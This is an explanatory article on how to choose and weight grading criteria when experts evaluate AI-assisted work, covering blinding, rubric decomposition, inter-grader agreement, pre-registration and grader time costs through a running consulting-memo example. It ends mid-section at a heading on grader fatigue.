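# Choosing grading criteria for expert evaluation of AI-assisted work when time and stamina are limited

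## What does an expert grader of AI-assisted work do?

An expert grader of AI-assisted work reads a legal brief, budget, research plan or other piece of work that a person made with the help of an AI system, and judges how good it is. Researchers hire such graders to find out whether AI helps people do better work. AI developers also hire them, often to judge work that a model produced alone. The graders usually work in the relevant field, because a lawyer will see faults in a brief that a layperson would miss. Their time is expensive and their concentration runs out, so the study's designer must decide what they should focus on.

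### Forty market memos

Suppose a consulting firm wants to know whether an AI system improves its consultants' market memos. It asks 40 consultants to write a two-page memo advising the chief executive of a coffee machine maker on which foreign country to enter first. The firm randomly chooses 20 of them to have access to the AI system, because consultants who choose to use AI may already differ from the rest in skill or enthusiasm. The other 20 work without it. By the end of the day the firm has 40 memos. Each finished piece of work is an output.

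The firm then asks three senior consultants who know the industry to grade the memos. Before they start, it writes down what a good memo should do. One entry is "recommends the country that the sales figures support", another is "names the source of each market estimate", and another is "could go to the client without rewriting". Each entry is a criterion, and the criteria with their points or levels make up the rubric. The graders answer some criteria with yes or no and score others on a scale, say from 0 to 4. The firm's rubric has 25 criteria.

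The firm has to use the same rubric for both groups of memos and settle it before anyone reads a memo. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for experiments on how AI affects people's performance, explains why. AI may be strong on different aspects of quality than people are, and researchers who dislike their first result will be somewhat tempted to redefine quality afterwards.

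### Hiding who used AI

The firm strips names and file data from the memos, shuffles them, and does not tell the graders who used AI. Researchers call this blinding and do it because a label can change a grader's marks even when the work stays the same. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether a label described the author as junior or senior and whether it disclosed AI use. Engineers rated the code lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they believed a junior colleague had written it.

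The AI label had no detectable effect, but nearly all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. That penalty came from reviewers who had not taken up AI themselves. Hiding the label is still worthwhile, because a firm rarely knows beforehand which kind of grader it has hired and removing a label takes almost no effort.

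However, blinding often hides the source of the work only partly. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare unlabelled work by models alone with work by human professionals. They concede that the experts may still have guessed the source from the style, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The consulting firm cannot remove such traces without altering the memos it wants to grade.

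### One overall judgement or many separate ones

In holistic grading, the grader reads a memo and gives it a single mark, say 7 out of 10, deciding privately how much the arithmetic should count relative to the prose. In analytic grading, the grader judges each of the 25 criteria separately, and the firm combines the results into a score.

Syracuse University's *Analytic Rubrics*, a guide for teaching staff, says that holistic grading is quicker because the grader makes fewer decisions, but that it lacks detailed feedback. If the memos written with AI average 7 and the others average 6, the firm learns that AI probably helped, but not whether the consultants reasoned better or only wrote more smoothly.

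Analytic grading answers that question and makes graders look more closely. But assessors find it hard to judge each category separately from their general impression, according to the Council of Europe's *Common European Framework of Reference for Languages*, a standard reference for language examiners. A grader who enjoys a memo's opening page may mark its market estimates generously. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and it means that 25 scores may hold much less information than 25 independent scores would.

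Evaluators can also ask graders for both scores on separate criteria and an overall rating. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used graders with a master's degree or a doctorate, who read analytical essays without knowing who had used AI. Three or four graders read each essay, scored it on five criteria and then gave it an overall rating, all on a scale from 0 to 10. The overall rating can reflect merits and faults that the five criteria miss.

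### Agreement, reliability and validity

The firm uses three graders because one person's marks are weak evidence for a conclusion. Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, describe some of the older evidence from schools. In 1912 Starch and Elliott asked 142 teachers to mark the same two English papers out of 100. The marks ran from 60 to 97 on one paper and from 50 to 97 on the other. Teachers can also give the same work different marks on different occasions. In 1930 Eells had 61 teachers mark the same work twice, 11 weeks apart, and on most of the assignments only about a quarter of them gave the same mark again. Reliability is how far scores would stay the same with other graders or on another occasion.

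Percentage agreement overstates how consistent graders are, since two people will often agree by luck. Suppose two of the firm's graders answer yes or no to "names the source of each market estimate" for 40 memos. Each says yes to 32, and they give the same answer on 34, which is 85% agreement. But two graders who each said yes to a random 80% of memos would agree on about 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 for a shared yes, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for a shared no). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance. Here it is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

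Breaking up the judgement seems to help graders agree. Jönsson and Balan randomly assigned 24 teachers to two groups to grade the English writing of four pupils. One group graded each assignment as it came in over a semester and then settled on a final grade. The other received all the work at once and graded it as a whole. Teachers in the first group agreed on 66% of final grades (kappa 0.60), against 46% in the second (kappa 0.41). The study is small, and it split the work by assignment, whereas a rubric splits it by criterion, so it supports analytic grading of memos only indirectly. Both groups put the pupils in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.94), so the teachers disagreed much more about what grade a pupil deserved than about who wrote better.

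Training also raises agreement between graders. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends practice sessions in which graders compare their marks, checks for drift during grading, and a minimum level of agreement that researchers set in advance.

Graders can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. If all three counted spelling mistakes, their scores would match but be of little use in judging whether the chief executive should follow the advice. Validity is how well scores measure what they are meant to measure, and with AI-assisted work it can decide the result of a study. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a real experiment similar to the memo example, in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. Some had access to GPT-4, the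 most capable model available at the time (2023), and the researchers had picked a problem that it tended to get wrong. Among consultants without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% and 60% in the two groups with AI.

Graders who did not know the right answer also scored the recommendations for coherence and persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 10. The consultants without AI averaged 5.9, and the two groups with AI averaged 6.9 and 7.3. Researchers would have concluded that AI helped if they had kept only the coherence score, and that it did harm if they had kept only correctness. Models have improved much since GPT-4, but fluent writing can still hide a weak argument, and dropping the wrong criterion can still reverse a finding.

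### Why the grader has to be an expert

Some of the firm's 25 criteria need no expert. If the brief includes a spreadsheet, a clerk or a short program can use it as an answer key to check whether the sales figures in a memo were copied correctly. There is no answer key for "could go to the client without rewriting", because good memos can differ in what they recommend, what they leave out and how they treat a reader who may not welcome the advice. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their experts often weighed structure, style, format and relevance as well as correctness.

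Programmers come closer than most professions to having an answer key, because they write automated tests that a piece of code either passes or fails. But these tests can miss problems that people find by reading the code. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed by hand 15 code changes written by an AI agent and found none ready to use as it stood. It estimated that even the changes that passed the human-written tests needed 26 more minutes of work on average. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the people who maintain the software projects would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, depending on the model, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. METR notes that the models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their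 code after feedback. Newer models may also do better.

Before grading starts, experts decide what belongs in the rubric, and they do not all choose the same criteria. In checks for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark built on business cases, experts independently wrote rubrics for the same cases. Their rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two experts' rubrics for the same case typically differed in length by 3.6 criteria.

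### Two meanings of ranking

People who plan a grading study often use "rank-ordering" to mean two different things. Criterion ranking puts the criteria in order of importance, which the firm does before grading starts. It might decide that a sound recommendation matters most and tidy headings least, and then give the first more points or drop the second. Output ranking puts the memos in order of quality, which is how the graders grade them.

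*MKA* (2026), a benchmark of 200 professional tasks that AI models carry out alone, uses the first kind. Experts give each criterion a weight from 1 to 5, and a model's score on a task is the total weight of the criteria it satisfied divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Weights can change which output wins. For example, two memos might be graded on three criteria from the memo rubric: a sound recommendation (weight 5), a clear structure (2) and named sources (2). If memo A meets only the first criterion and memo B meets only the other two, B wins by two to one when all criteria count equally. With the weights, A wins with 5/9 (56%) to B's 4/9 (44%).

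*GDPval* uses the second kind. Its graders received two or more unlabelled pieces of work on the same task and ranked them without a list of criteria to score. Each comparison still took over an hour on average. A ranking also doesn't show whether any memo is good enough to send, because the best of 40 poor memos still comes first. The firm can also combine the two kinds by ranking its criteria, keeping the top few, and asking graders to compare memos with those in mind.

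### What each criterion costs

A grader who scores 40 memos on 25 criteria makes 1,000 judgements, and three graders make 3,000. At one minute per judgement, that takes 50 hours, or almost 17 hours for each grader, on top of the time spent reading the memos. Holistic grading of the same memos would take 120 judgements. Each criterion the firm adds to the rubric requires another 120.

Twenty-five is modest compared with the *MKA* rubrics, which contain 14,284 criteria across the 200 tasks, or about 71 per task. The benchmark uses an AI grader to judge them. With 71 criteria, the firm's three experts would have to make 8,520 judgements.

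Long rubrics exist because short ones miss things. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write follow-ups to published research papers, measures this with "rubric coverage". The original papers' authors criticised the AI-written follow-ups, and coverage is the share of their criticisms that at least one rubric item addressed. If the firm's senior consultants raised 20 complaints about a batch of memos and the rubric had a criterion for 15 of them, its coverage would be 75%. Adding criteria can raise coverage, but each addition takes time and attention from the others, and a tired grader may judge all of them worse.

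Examiners faced this problem long before AI. The Council of Europe treats feasibility as a basic requirement of assessment, alongside validity and reliability, and says its own long catalogue of language skills "must be comprehensive, but all its users must be selective". If the consulting firm cut its criteria from 25 to ten, its graders would make 1,200 judgements instead of 3,000, but none of them would be required to check the memos against the other 15 criteria.

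## How have studies of AI-assisted work graded the results?

Several recent studies had people grade work on only five criteria, while the consulting firm wrote 25 for its memos. The criteria differ between studies because the work ranged from legal drafting to essays and medical answers. Even researchers who justify each criterion may not explain why they stopped at five. The choice of criteria can affect the result, because AI often helps on some and not on others.

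### Legal work by students

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) report the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. They had law students complete realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, timed them and graded the results blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

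Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before it answers, and Vincent AI, which grounds its answers in legal sources. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, reports that 127 students from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota each completed six tasks, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. The tasks included an email to a client, a non-disclosure agreement and an analysis of a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit.

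The researchers graded the work on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, lawyers did the grading blind. If every student finished every task, there were 762 pieces of work, and one round of grading took 3,810 judgements, five for each piece.

Students produced better work with AI on four of the six tasks. According to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025), the gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, while the evidence on accuracy was mixed. The one exception was a task centred on a single document, the complaint, where o1-preview made students more accurate. Needham reports that o1-preview also improved their legal analysis on three tasks.

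Three of the five criteria concern presentation, so presentation would make up 60% of a simple average of the scores. Suppose an AI tool raises clarity, organisation and professionalism by one point each and lowers accuracy by one point. The average still rises by 0.4 points, and a reader who saw only the average would conclude that the tool had improved the legal work. Schwarcz and his co-authors avoided this problem by reporting results for separate criteria. Needham gives no reason for choosing these five criteria, or for having three on presentation and one on accuracy.

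Schwarcz and three other Minnesota professors published a further trial with about 100 law students in April 2026. One group used AI from the start and the other used it only to edit at the end, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, students who used AI to gather the legal sources did 50% to 70% better at that stage than those who did not, and they also did better at the next stage, when nobody had AI. It also reports that some of the strongest drafts got worse in the last stage, when everyone revised a memo with AI.

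Minnesota Law does not explain who graded the memos or on which criteria, which makes these results hard to interpret. Raising a grade by one level, from 2 to 3, is a 50% improvement on a scale from 0 to 4, but if the same five levels are numbered 1 to 5, the rise is from 3 to 4, or 33%. Readers also cannot tell whether the strong drafts lost some of their legal reasoning or only became less well written.

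### Physicians' comparisons of AI answers

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes its grading in much more detail. It studied answers that AI systems wrote alone. The questions came mostly from physicians who had put them to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. OpenEvidence and three general models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) each answered them. Then 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written each one.

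For each pair, the physicians judged which answer was more accurate, more useful for patient care, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete. They chose from five options ranging from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better".

Feng and colleagues give a reason for each criterion. They chose accuracy because it matters most, whatever an answer's style. They added usefulness, source quality and verifiability because a physician must be able to act on an answer and trust it. They included completeness to account for answers that are correct but leave something out. They do not explain why they used five criteria rather than more or fewer.

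Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to grade a pair of answers, including reading time, or about 25 seconds per criterion. No physician received more than 18 questions, which would take about 38 minutes at that pace. A comparison in *GDPval* took over an hour, though its graders were comparing finished professional work. Recruiting physicians was still difficult, and only about 1.2% of the 12,000 whom OpenEvidence emailed completed the evaluation.

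Few answer pairs had more than one grader. The physicians made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions, and the researchers drew a new pair of systems at random each time. When two physicians judged the same pair, Feng and colleagues counted them as agreeing if their choices were within one step of each other on the five-point scale. By this lenient measure, the physicians agreed 74% to 77% of the time. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the criteria but only 0.09 for verifiability.

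The physicians therefore made a fifth of their judgements on a criterion where they agreed little more than chance would predict. About two-thirds of them saw the answers without citations, which may have left them with little to verify. The missing citations cannot fully explain the low agreement, because the physicians agreed more about source quality, which should depend on citations just as much.

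The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five criteria. Feng and colleagues report a "win difference", the percentage of comparisons that a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Claude and Gemini were nearly level on accuracy, but on usefulness Gemini scored +3.5 and Claude −13.7. Dropping criteria in this study would not have changed which system came first, but it could have changed which came second.

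Ratings on some criteria also partly reflected length. On accuracy and completeness, every system had a positive win difference when its answer was the longer one. Longer answers may contain more correct information, but physicians may also favor length itself. Source quality ratings depended least on length.

OpenEvidence conducted the survey, following a plan agreed with the researchers, who have no affiliation with the company. Another study reached the opposite conclusion, that general models outperformed specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on several criteria. In that study, 12 physicians from a single institution scored each answer on its own, using a four-point scale and a standard rubric. Its questions also differed, as they came from a workplace version of ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues cannot say how much of the disagreement comes from the grading.

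### Work that is hard to score

Professionals have some shared idea of what makes a legal memo or a medical answer good, but less of one for research. METR's capability update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covers research tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments and did so less well than people.

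Usefulness is a sensible criterion for the test designs because the graders were potential users of the tests. But when every design fails, a single verdict can't separate a model whose designs were nearly good enough from one whose designs were hopeless.

METR has also avoided the problem by choosing a task with a measurable result. In its pilot trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a script run faster. The script fine-tuned an AI model, meaning it trained an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

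Measuring the script's running time requires no expert grader or rubric, so fatigue doesn't affect the result. But running time, like automated tests of code, doesn't show whether another programmer could understand or maintain the script.

The table compares these studies. "Not given" means the account named in the first column omits the detail, though the original paper may include it.

| Study | Who graded | Criteria and scale | Graders and time per output | Blind | Reason for the criteria |
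|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical answers (Feng and colleagues) | 149 physicians, matched by specialty | Five, on a five-point preference scale | Usually one physician per pair; median 127 seconds | Yes | A reason for each, none for the number |
| Opposing clinical study, as Feng and colleagues describe it | 12 physicians at one institution | Standard rubric, on a four-point scale | Not given | Not given | Not given |
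| Law students with o1-preview or Vincent, as Needham describes it | The researchers; lawyers, according to Law360 | Five; scale not given | Not given | Yes, according to Law360 | Not given |
| AI-designed tests, as Newsroom America describes them | METR researchers | Usefulness; scale not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Faster script (METR) | Nobody | Running time | No grading time | Not needed | The result is measurable |

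### What goes wrong when researchers choose criteria afterwards

Suppose the consulting firm grades its 40 memos on all 25 criteria and only then decides which to report. Even if AI made no difference to quality, each criterion would have a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant difference at the usual threshold. If the criteria were independent, the chance of at least one such difference would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. The halo effect lowers this figure by making the scores rise and fall together, but the firm would still have a good chance of finding a criterion on which AI seemed to help, and could build its report around it.

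Researchers can also bias a rubric without looking at any scores. Someone at the firm might like the tables of risks in several memos and add the criterion "sets out the risks in a table". If the AI system tends to produce such tables, this criterion raises the scores of AI-assisted memos, whether or not the chief executive wants a table. Someone who noticed invented sources in a few memos might instead change the rubric in a way that lowers those scores. Blinding does not prevent either mistake, because the reader can respond to a pattern without knowing which group it comes from.

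Pre-registration makes changes to the grading criteria visible. Before collecting data, researchers file a dated plan in a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework's, so readers can later compare it with the published results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers register all their criteria this way. If they have to change a criterion during the study, they should report the results under both the old and new versions.

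In the plan, researchers should also name one primary outcome, the result they will use to judge whether the AI system succeeded. This can be a single criterion or a combination of several, provided the researchers fix and justify the weights in advance. The consulting firm could register a total score in which a sound recommendation counts for half and nine other criteria make up the rest. It could still report that AI improved the headings, but readers would know this was a secondary result.

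The guidelines also set a stricter significance threshold of 0.5%, instead of 5%, for new claims about the effects of AI. In the example of 25 independent criteria, this would cut the chance of at least one false result from 72% to about 12%. Meeting this threshold requires a larger study, since a small group of memos will rarely give such strong evidence.

Feng and colleagues kept the usual 5% threshold but specified their analysis in advance, and their statistician didn't know which system was which. With five criteria and four systems, their main analysis had 20 tests, so they could expect about one false positive if the systems were equally good. OpenEvidence's advantage met even the stricter threshold on every criterion, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

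Criteria fixed early may miss faults that become obvious only when people read real work. A pilot can solve much of this problem. The firm could ask five consultants outside the 40 to write memos, and have its graders test the rubric on them. The guidelines recommend checking at this stage whether graders agree, whether the rubric matches expert judgement, and whether scores bunch at the top or bottom of the scale. If all five pilot memos name their sources, that criterion will probably do little to separate the two groups. If graders cannot agree on what "easy to verify" means, the firm can reword the criterion or drop it. The firm then registers the revised list and makes no further changes.

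A registered plan offers only limited protection. Researchers can register a vague outcome such as "overall quality" and decide later what it means, or register ten outcomes and publish only the four they prefer. The guideline writers also acknowledge that no one has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines turn out better.

Graders can also become more or less strict in applying a fixed list of criteria as they go. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight reports for an AI safety competition whose organisers expected each report to take 20 to 30 minutes to judge. He wrote down four criteria before he began, and read seven of the reports in one evening. A script he used to check himself showed that his standard had slipped by three-quarters of a level.

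None of the 33 guidelines specifies how many criteria to use. If the consulting firm registers all 25 criteria, its graders have to judge every memo on all of them, and dropping any criterion later will look like an attempt to hide a result. So the firm has to shorten the list before it files the plan.

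## Why does breaking a task into parts produce so many criteria?

The consulting firm got its 25 criteria by splitting one large question, whether a memo is good, into smaller ones that a grader can answer quickly. Evaluators call this decomposition. It has no natural end because a writer can split almost any criterion again, and some evaluators have ended up with hundreds for a single task.

### How a tree of criteria becomes a score

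*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate published machine learning research from scratch. The agent has to write the code, run the experiments and obtain the paper's results. The rubric for each paper is a tree, with the goal of reproducing the paper's main contributions at the top. The researchers split that goal into one sub-goal per contribution, then kept splitting each sub-goal into more specific outcomes until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each item in under 15 minutes.

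These last items are the leaves, and each scores 1 if the agent's work meets it and 0 if not. Every item also has a weight, which sets its importance relative to the other items under the same heading. A heading's score is the weighted average of the scores of the items directly beneath it, and repeating this calculation up to the top gives the final score.

The consulting firm could build a small tree for its memos, with recommendation (weight 5), evidence (3) and presentation (2) as the main branches. It might divide evidence into market size (2) and import costs (1), and write two leaves for each part. In the table, the two leaves in each pair have equal weights, except in the first pair, where the recommendation itself has three times the weight of the comparison.

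| Part of the memo | Leaf | Share of final score | Example memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Recommends the country that the sales figures support | 37.5% | Met |
| Recommendation | Compares it with a second country | 12.5% | Not met |
| Evidence: market size | Copies the sales figures correctly | 10% | Met |
| Evidence: market size | Names the source of each market estimate | 10% | Not met |
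| Evidence: import costs | States the import duty | 5% | Met |
| Evidence: import costs | States the shipping cost | 5% | Not met |
| Presentation | Has a clear structure | 10% | Met |
| Presentation | Keeps to two pages | 10% | Met |

The example memo scores 0.75 on recommendation, 0.5 on evidence and 1 on presentation. Its final score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 72.5%.

A leaf's share of the final score is the product of the shares along its path. Evidence counts for 30% of the memo, import costs for a third of evidence, and the shipping cost for half of import costs, so the shipping cost is worth 0.3 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 5% of the score. A consultant who added it would raise the memo from 72.5% to 77.5%. If the firm split this leaf into ten equal checks on freight, insurance, storage and so on, each would be worth half a percentage point, and three graders marking 40 memos would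 have to make 1,200 judgements to determine 5% of the score.

### The scale of real rubrics

PaperBench has 8,316 leaves for 20 papers, or about 416 per paper. The shortest rubric has 69 leaves and the longest has 1,963, so an average leaf in the longest is worth about 0.05% of the score. Of those 1,963 leaves, 1,815 check only whether the agent's code carried out a particular step.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how AI models answer health questions, has far more criteria in total but many fewer per task. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, based on HealthBench's paper and public release. ClinConsensus has 75,000 criteria, exactly 30 for each case.

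For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote questions and criteria in law and finance. Each question has a flat list of criteria instead of a tree, with weights from −10 to 10. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. As in *MKA*, the score is the weight earned divided by the total positive weight, but here faults subtract from the weight earned. An answer that meets criteria worth 10 and 7, misses one worth 3 and commits a fault worth −8 scores (10 + 7 − 8) / 20, or 45%.

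| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Criteria per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (Starace and colleagues) | 20 research papers | 8,316 | 69 to 1,963 |
| HealthBench, as *ClinConsensus* describes it | 5,000 conversations | 48,562 | Median 11 |
| PRBench (Akyürek and colleagues) | 1,100 questions | 19,356 | 10 to 30 |
| *ClinConsensus* | 2,500 cases | 75,000 | 30 |

Rubrics on this scale take a long time to write. Each one in PaperBench took many tens of hours, spread over several weeks. Two research engineers drafted it, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors then corrected it. Starace and colleagues had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics in AI, reports that another benchmark, ExpertLongBench, needed over ten hours of expert time per task, and that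 ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours for some 2,600 criteria.

Grading is also slow and expensive. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one replication attempt by hand. For a cost comparison, they assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200 per attempt. Even 12 hours would allow less than two minutes per leaf on a rubric of average length, so they used an AI grader for their main results.

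### Why the lists grow

Rubric writers worry about leaving out a criterion that would have caught a serious fault. Akyürek and colleagues required the criteria to cover every aspect of a perfect answer, and each criterion to test only one thing. Anyone who follows both rules on a complicated task will write a long list.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rubrics Fail* that the worry is justified. They inserted a single error, such as a wrong dose, into each of a set of AI answers to medical questions, then had an AI grader score the original and altered versions with the benchmark's own rubric. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged that about 80% of the errors could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Yet the two versions most often got the same score. On HealthBench, the original scored higher about 60% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. On HealthBench Professional,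 which has about two criteria per question, the rubric did little better than chance.

In another test, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts, and the share of ties between correct and false answers rose from 3.6% to 39% on the hardest cases. But adding irrelevant criteria did not help, and wrong doses and thresholds were hard to anticipate. Even a long list catches only the errors that somebody foresaw, so a writer who tries to cover every possible error will never finish.

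Most of PaperBench's criteria exist to give partial credit. Replicating a paper means matching its results, so Starace and colleagues could have checked results alone. Only 566 of their 8,316 criteria check results, or about 28 per paper. The others check whether the agent wrote the right code or ran it, so an agent whose program crashes near the end still earns some credit. Partial credit is most useful when complete success is rare, and the best agent in their main test, in early 2025, scored only 21%. A firm grading experienced consultants needs it less, since most of their memos will be at least competent.

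Evaluators also expect graders to agree more on small objective checks than on broad impressions. Akyürek and colleagues required each criterion to be either true or false of an answer, in a way most readers would agree on. When two experts graded the same answers, their average kappa was 0.59, so they still disagreed on quite a few checks.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians had judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of them. Differences between criteria explained less than 7% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones, and missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the health question more than doubled the odds of a split. Rewriting the criteria would probably have removed little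 of this disagreement. But the study covered 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations, and graders may agree more about a criterion that names a specific fact.

*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a study of physics exams, supports that possibility. AI graders and instructors agreed more on skills with explicit rules, such as converting between vector forms, than on criteria that required them to interpret longer reasoning. Splitting a criterion should therefore help when the parts have explicit rules. In the memo tree, those parts are mostly the checks on figures and page length that the firm could give to a clerk.

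Higher agreement does not guarantee more valid scores. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubrics made AI graders agree more with one another but no more with people.

### What a sum of small checks can miss

When criteria have equal weights, minor ones can together outweigh a decisive one, as they did for the two memos graded on three criteria. Overlapping criteria can distort a score in a similar way. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an answer that makes a recommendation about longer hours beats one that explains their benefits and drawbacks, because three overlapping criteria all reward the recommendation.

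Unequal weights may not stop a memo from scoring well when it fails a decisive criterion. In the memo tree, a memo that recommended the wrong country but met the other seven criteria would score 87.5% if all eight counted equally. With the weights in the table, it would score 62.5%, which is still a respectable score for advice that could cost the client a lot of money.

Experts do not always choose weights that prevent this. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, studied 60 rubrics that people had written for AI agents' work. On average, an answer that failed only the lowest-weighted essential criterion would still keep 95% of the score. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare weights with importance, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. These figures are only suggestive, because an AI model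 simulating a panel of five experts decided which criteria were essential. *GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, makes a related complaint that the physicians who set HealthBench's weights gave no clear reason for putting one point above another.

Overlap is a problem even in short rubrics. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) used five criteria meant to measure different things, but their scores tended to rise and fall together. Across 210 attempts by AI agents, even the two least related criteria, correct data and usable format, had a correlation of 0.45. The number of criteria therefore overstates how many separate qualities the rubric measures. Each criterion still added some information about whether the work was acceptable, so correlation alone is a poor reason to delete one.

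Some overlap may be worth keeping. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) used AI models to write criteria from several different roles. It removed exact duplicates but kept criteria that were merely similar, because a point that several roles raise independently may be important. The firm could account for that importance with less grading by keeping one of the similar criteria and giving it more weight.

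A sum also leaves out how the parts fit together. A memo may have accurate figures, named sources and a clear structure, yet fail to convince because the figures do not support its recommendation. Chen and colleagues point out that some criteria only make sense if the work has met others, but a sum counts each one separately. For example, a memo that chooses the wrong country would still earn points for stating that country's import duty. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their trees do not specify exactly which requirements depend on which.

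The strongest evidence that breaking a task into parts loses something comes from legal work. In JudgmentBench, a test Chen and colleagues describe, rubric scores had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.91 for comparing outputs in pairs.

Detailed criteria may add little where a correct answer exists. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), AI graders given the full rubric had a reliability of 0.880 (1 is perfect), and those given only the official answer had 0.888. The firm could therefore grade the sales figures with its answer key alone, but it has no key for the rest of the memo.

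### Checks that other people can verify

The best argument for small checks is that someone else can audit them. A consultant who receives 7 out of 10 can't tell which part of the mark to dispute. If the grader instead marks "names the source of each market estimate" as not met, the consultant can open the memo and point to the sources.

Outsiders can inspect the criteria as well as the marks. Akyürek and colleagues asked experts who had not written the PRBench tasks whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and they agreed 93.9% of the time. Some of the evidence against detailed rubrics also exists only because of written records. Aich and colleagues could look for misplaced weights because the rubrics listed them, and Borgohain and Mariathas could study disagreement because the physicians had recorded a verdict on each criterion.

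An audit of the marks will not reveal a fault that no criterion covers. It also doesn't require the finest possible checks, since a colleague can review a broader judgement if the grader gives a reason for it. Starace and colleagues expect that evaluators will need to split a task less finely when the grader is more reliable. They were writing about AI graders, but the same should hold for a senior consultant, who can judge whether a memo's shipping estimate is realistic without ten separate checks of freight, insurance and storage.

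## What does fatigue do to a grader's judgement?

Applying the consulting firm's 25 criteria would take each grader almost 17 hours, not counting the reading, and the last memo may not get the same care as the first. Grader fatigue is a loss of accuracy, consistency or care that comes from grading for a long time. Most of the studies below found that judgements changed as the work went on, but not always in the same direction. Later work got lower marks in one large study and higher marks in a small one. It is also hard to tell whether fatigue caused these changes, because graders learn, lose interest and shift their standards over the same hours.

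### Shift patterns in a speaking test

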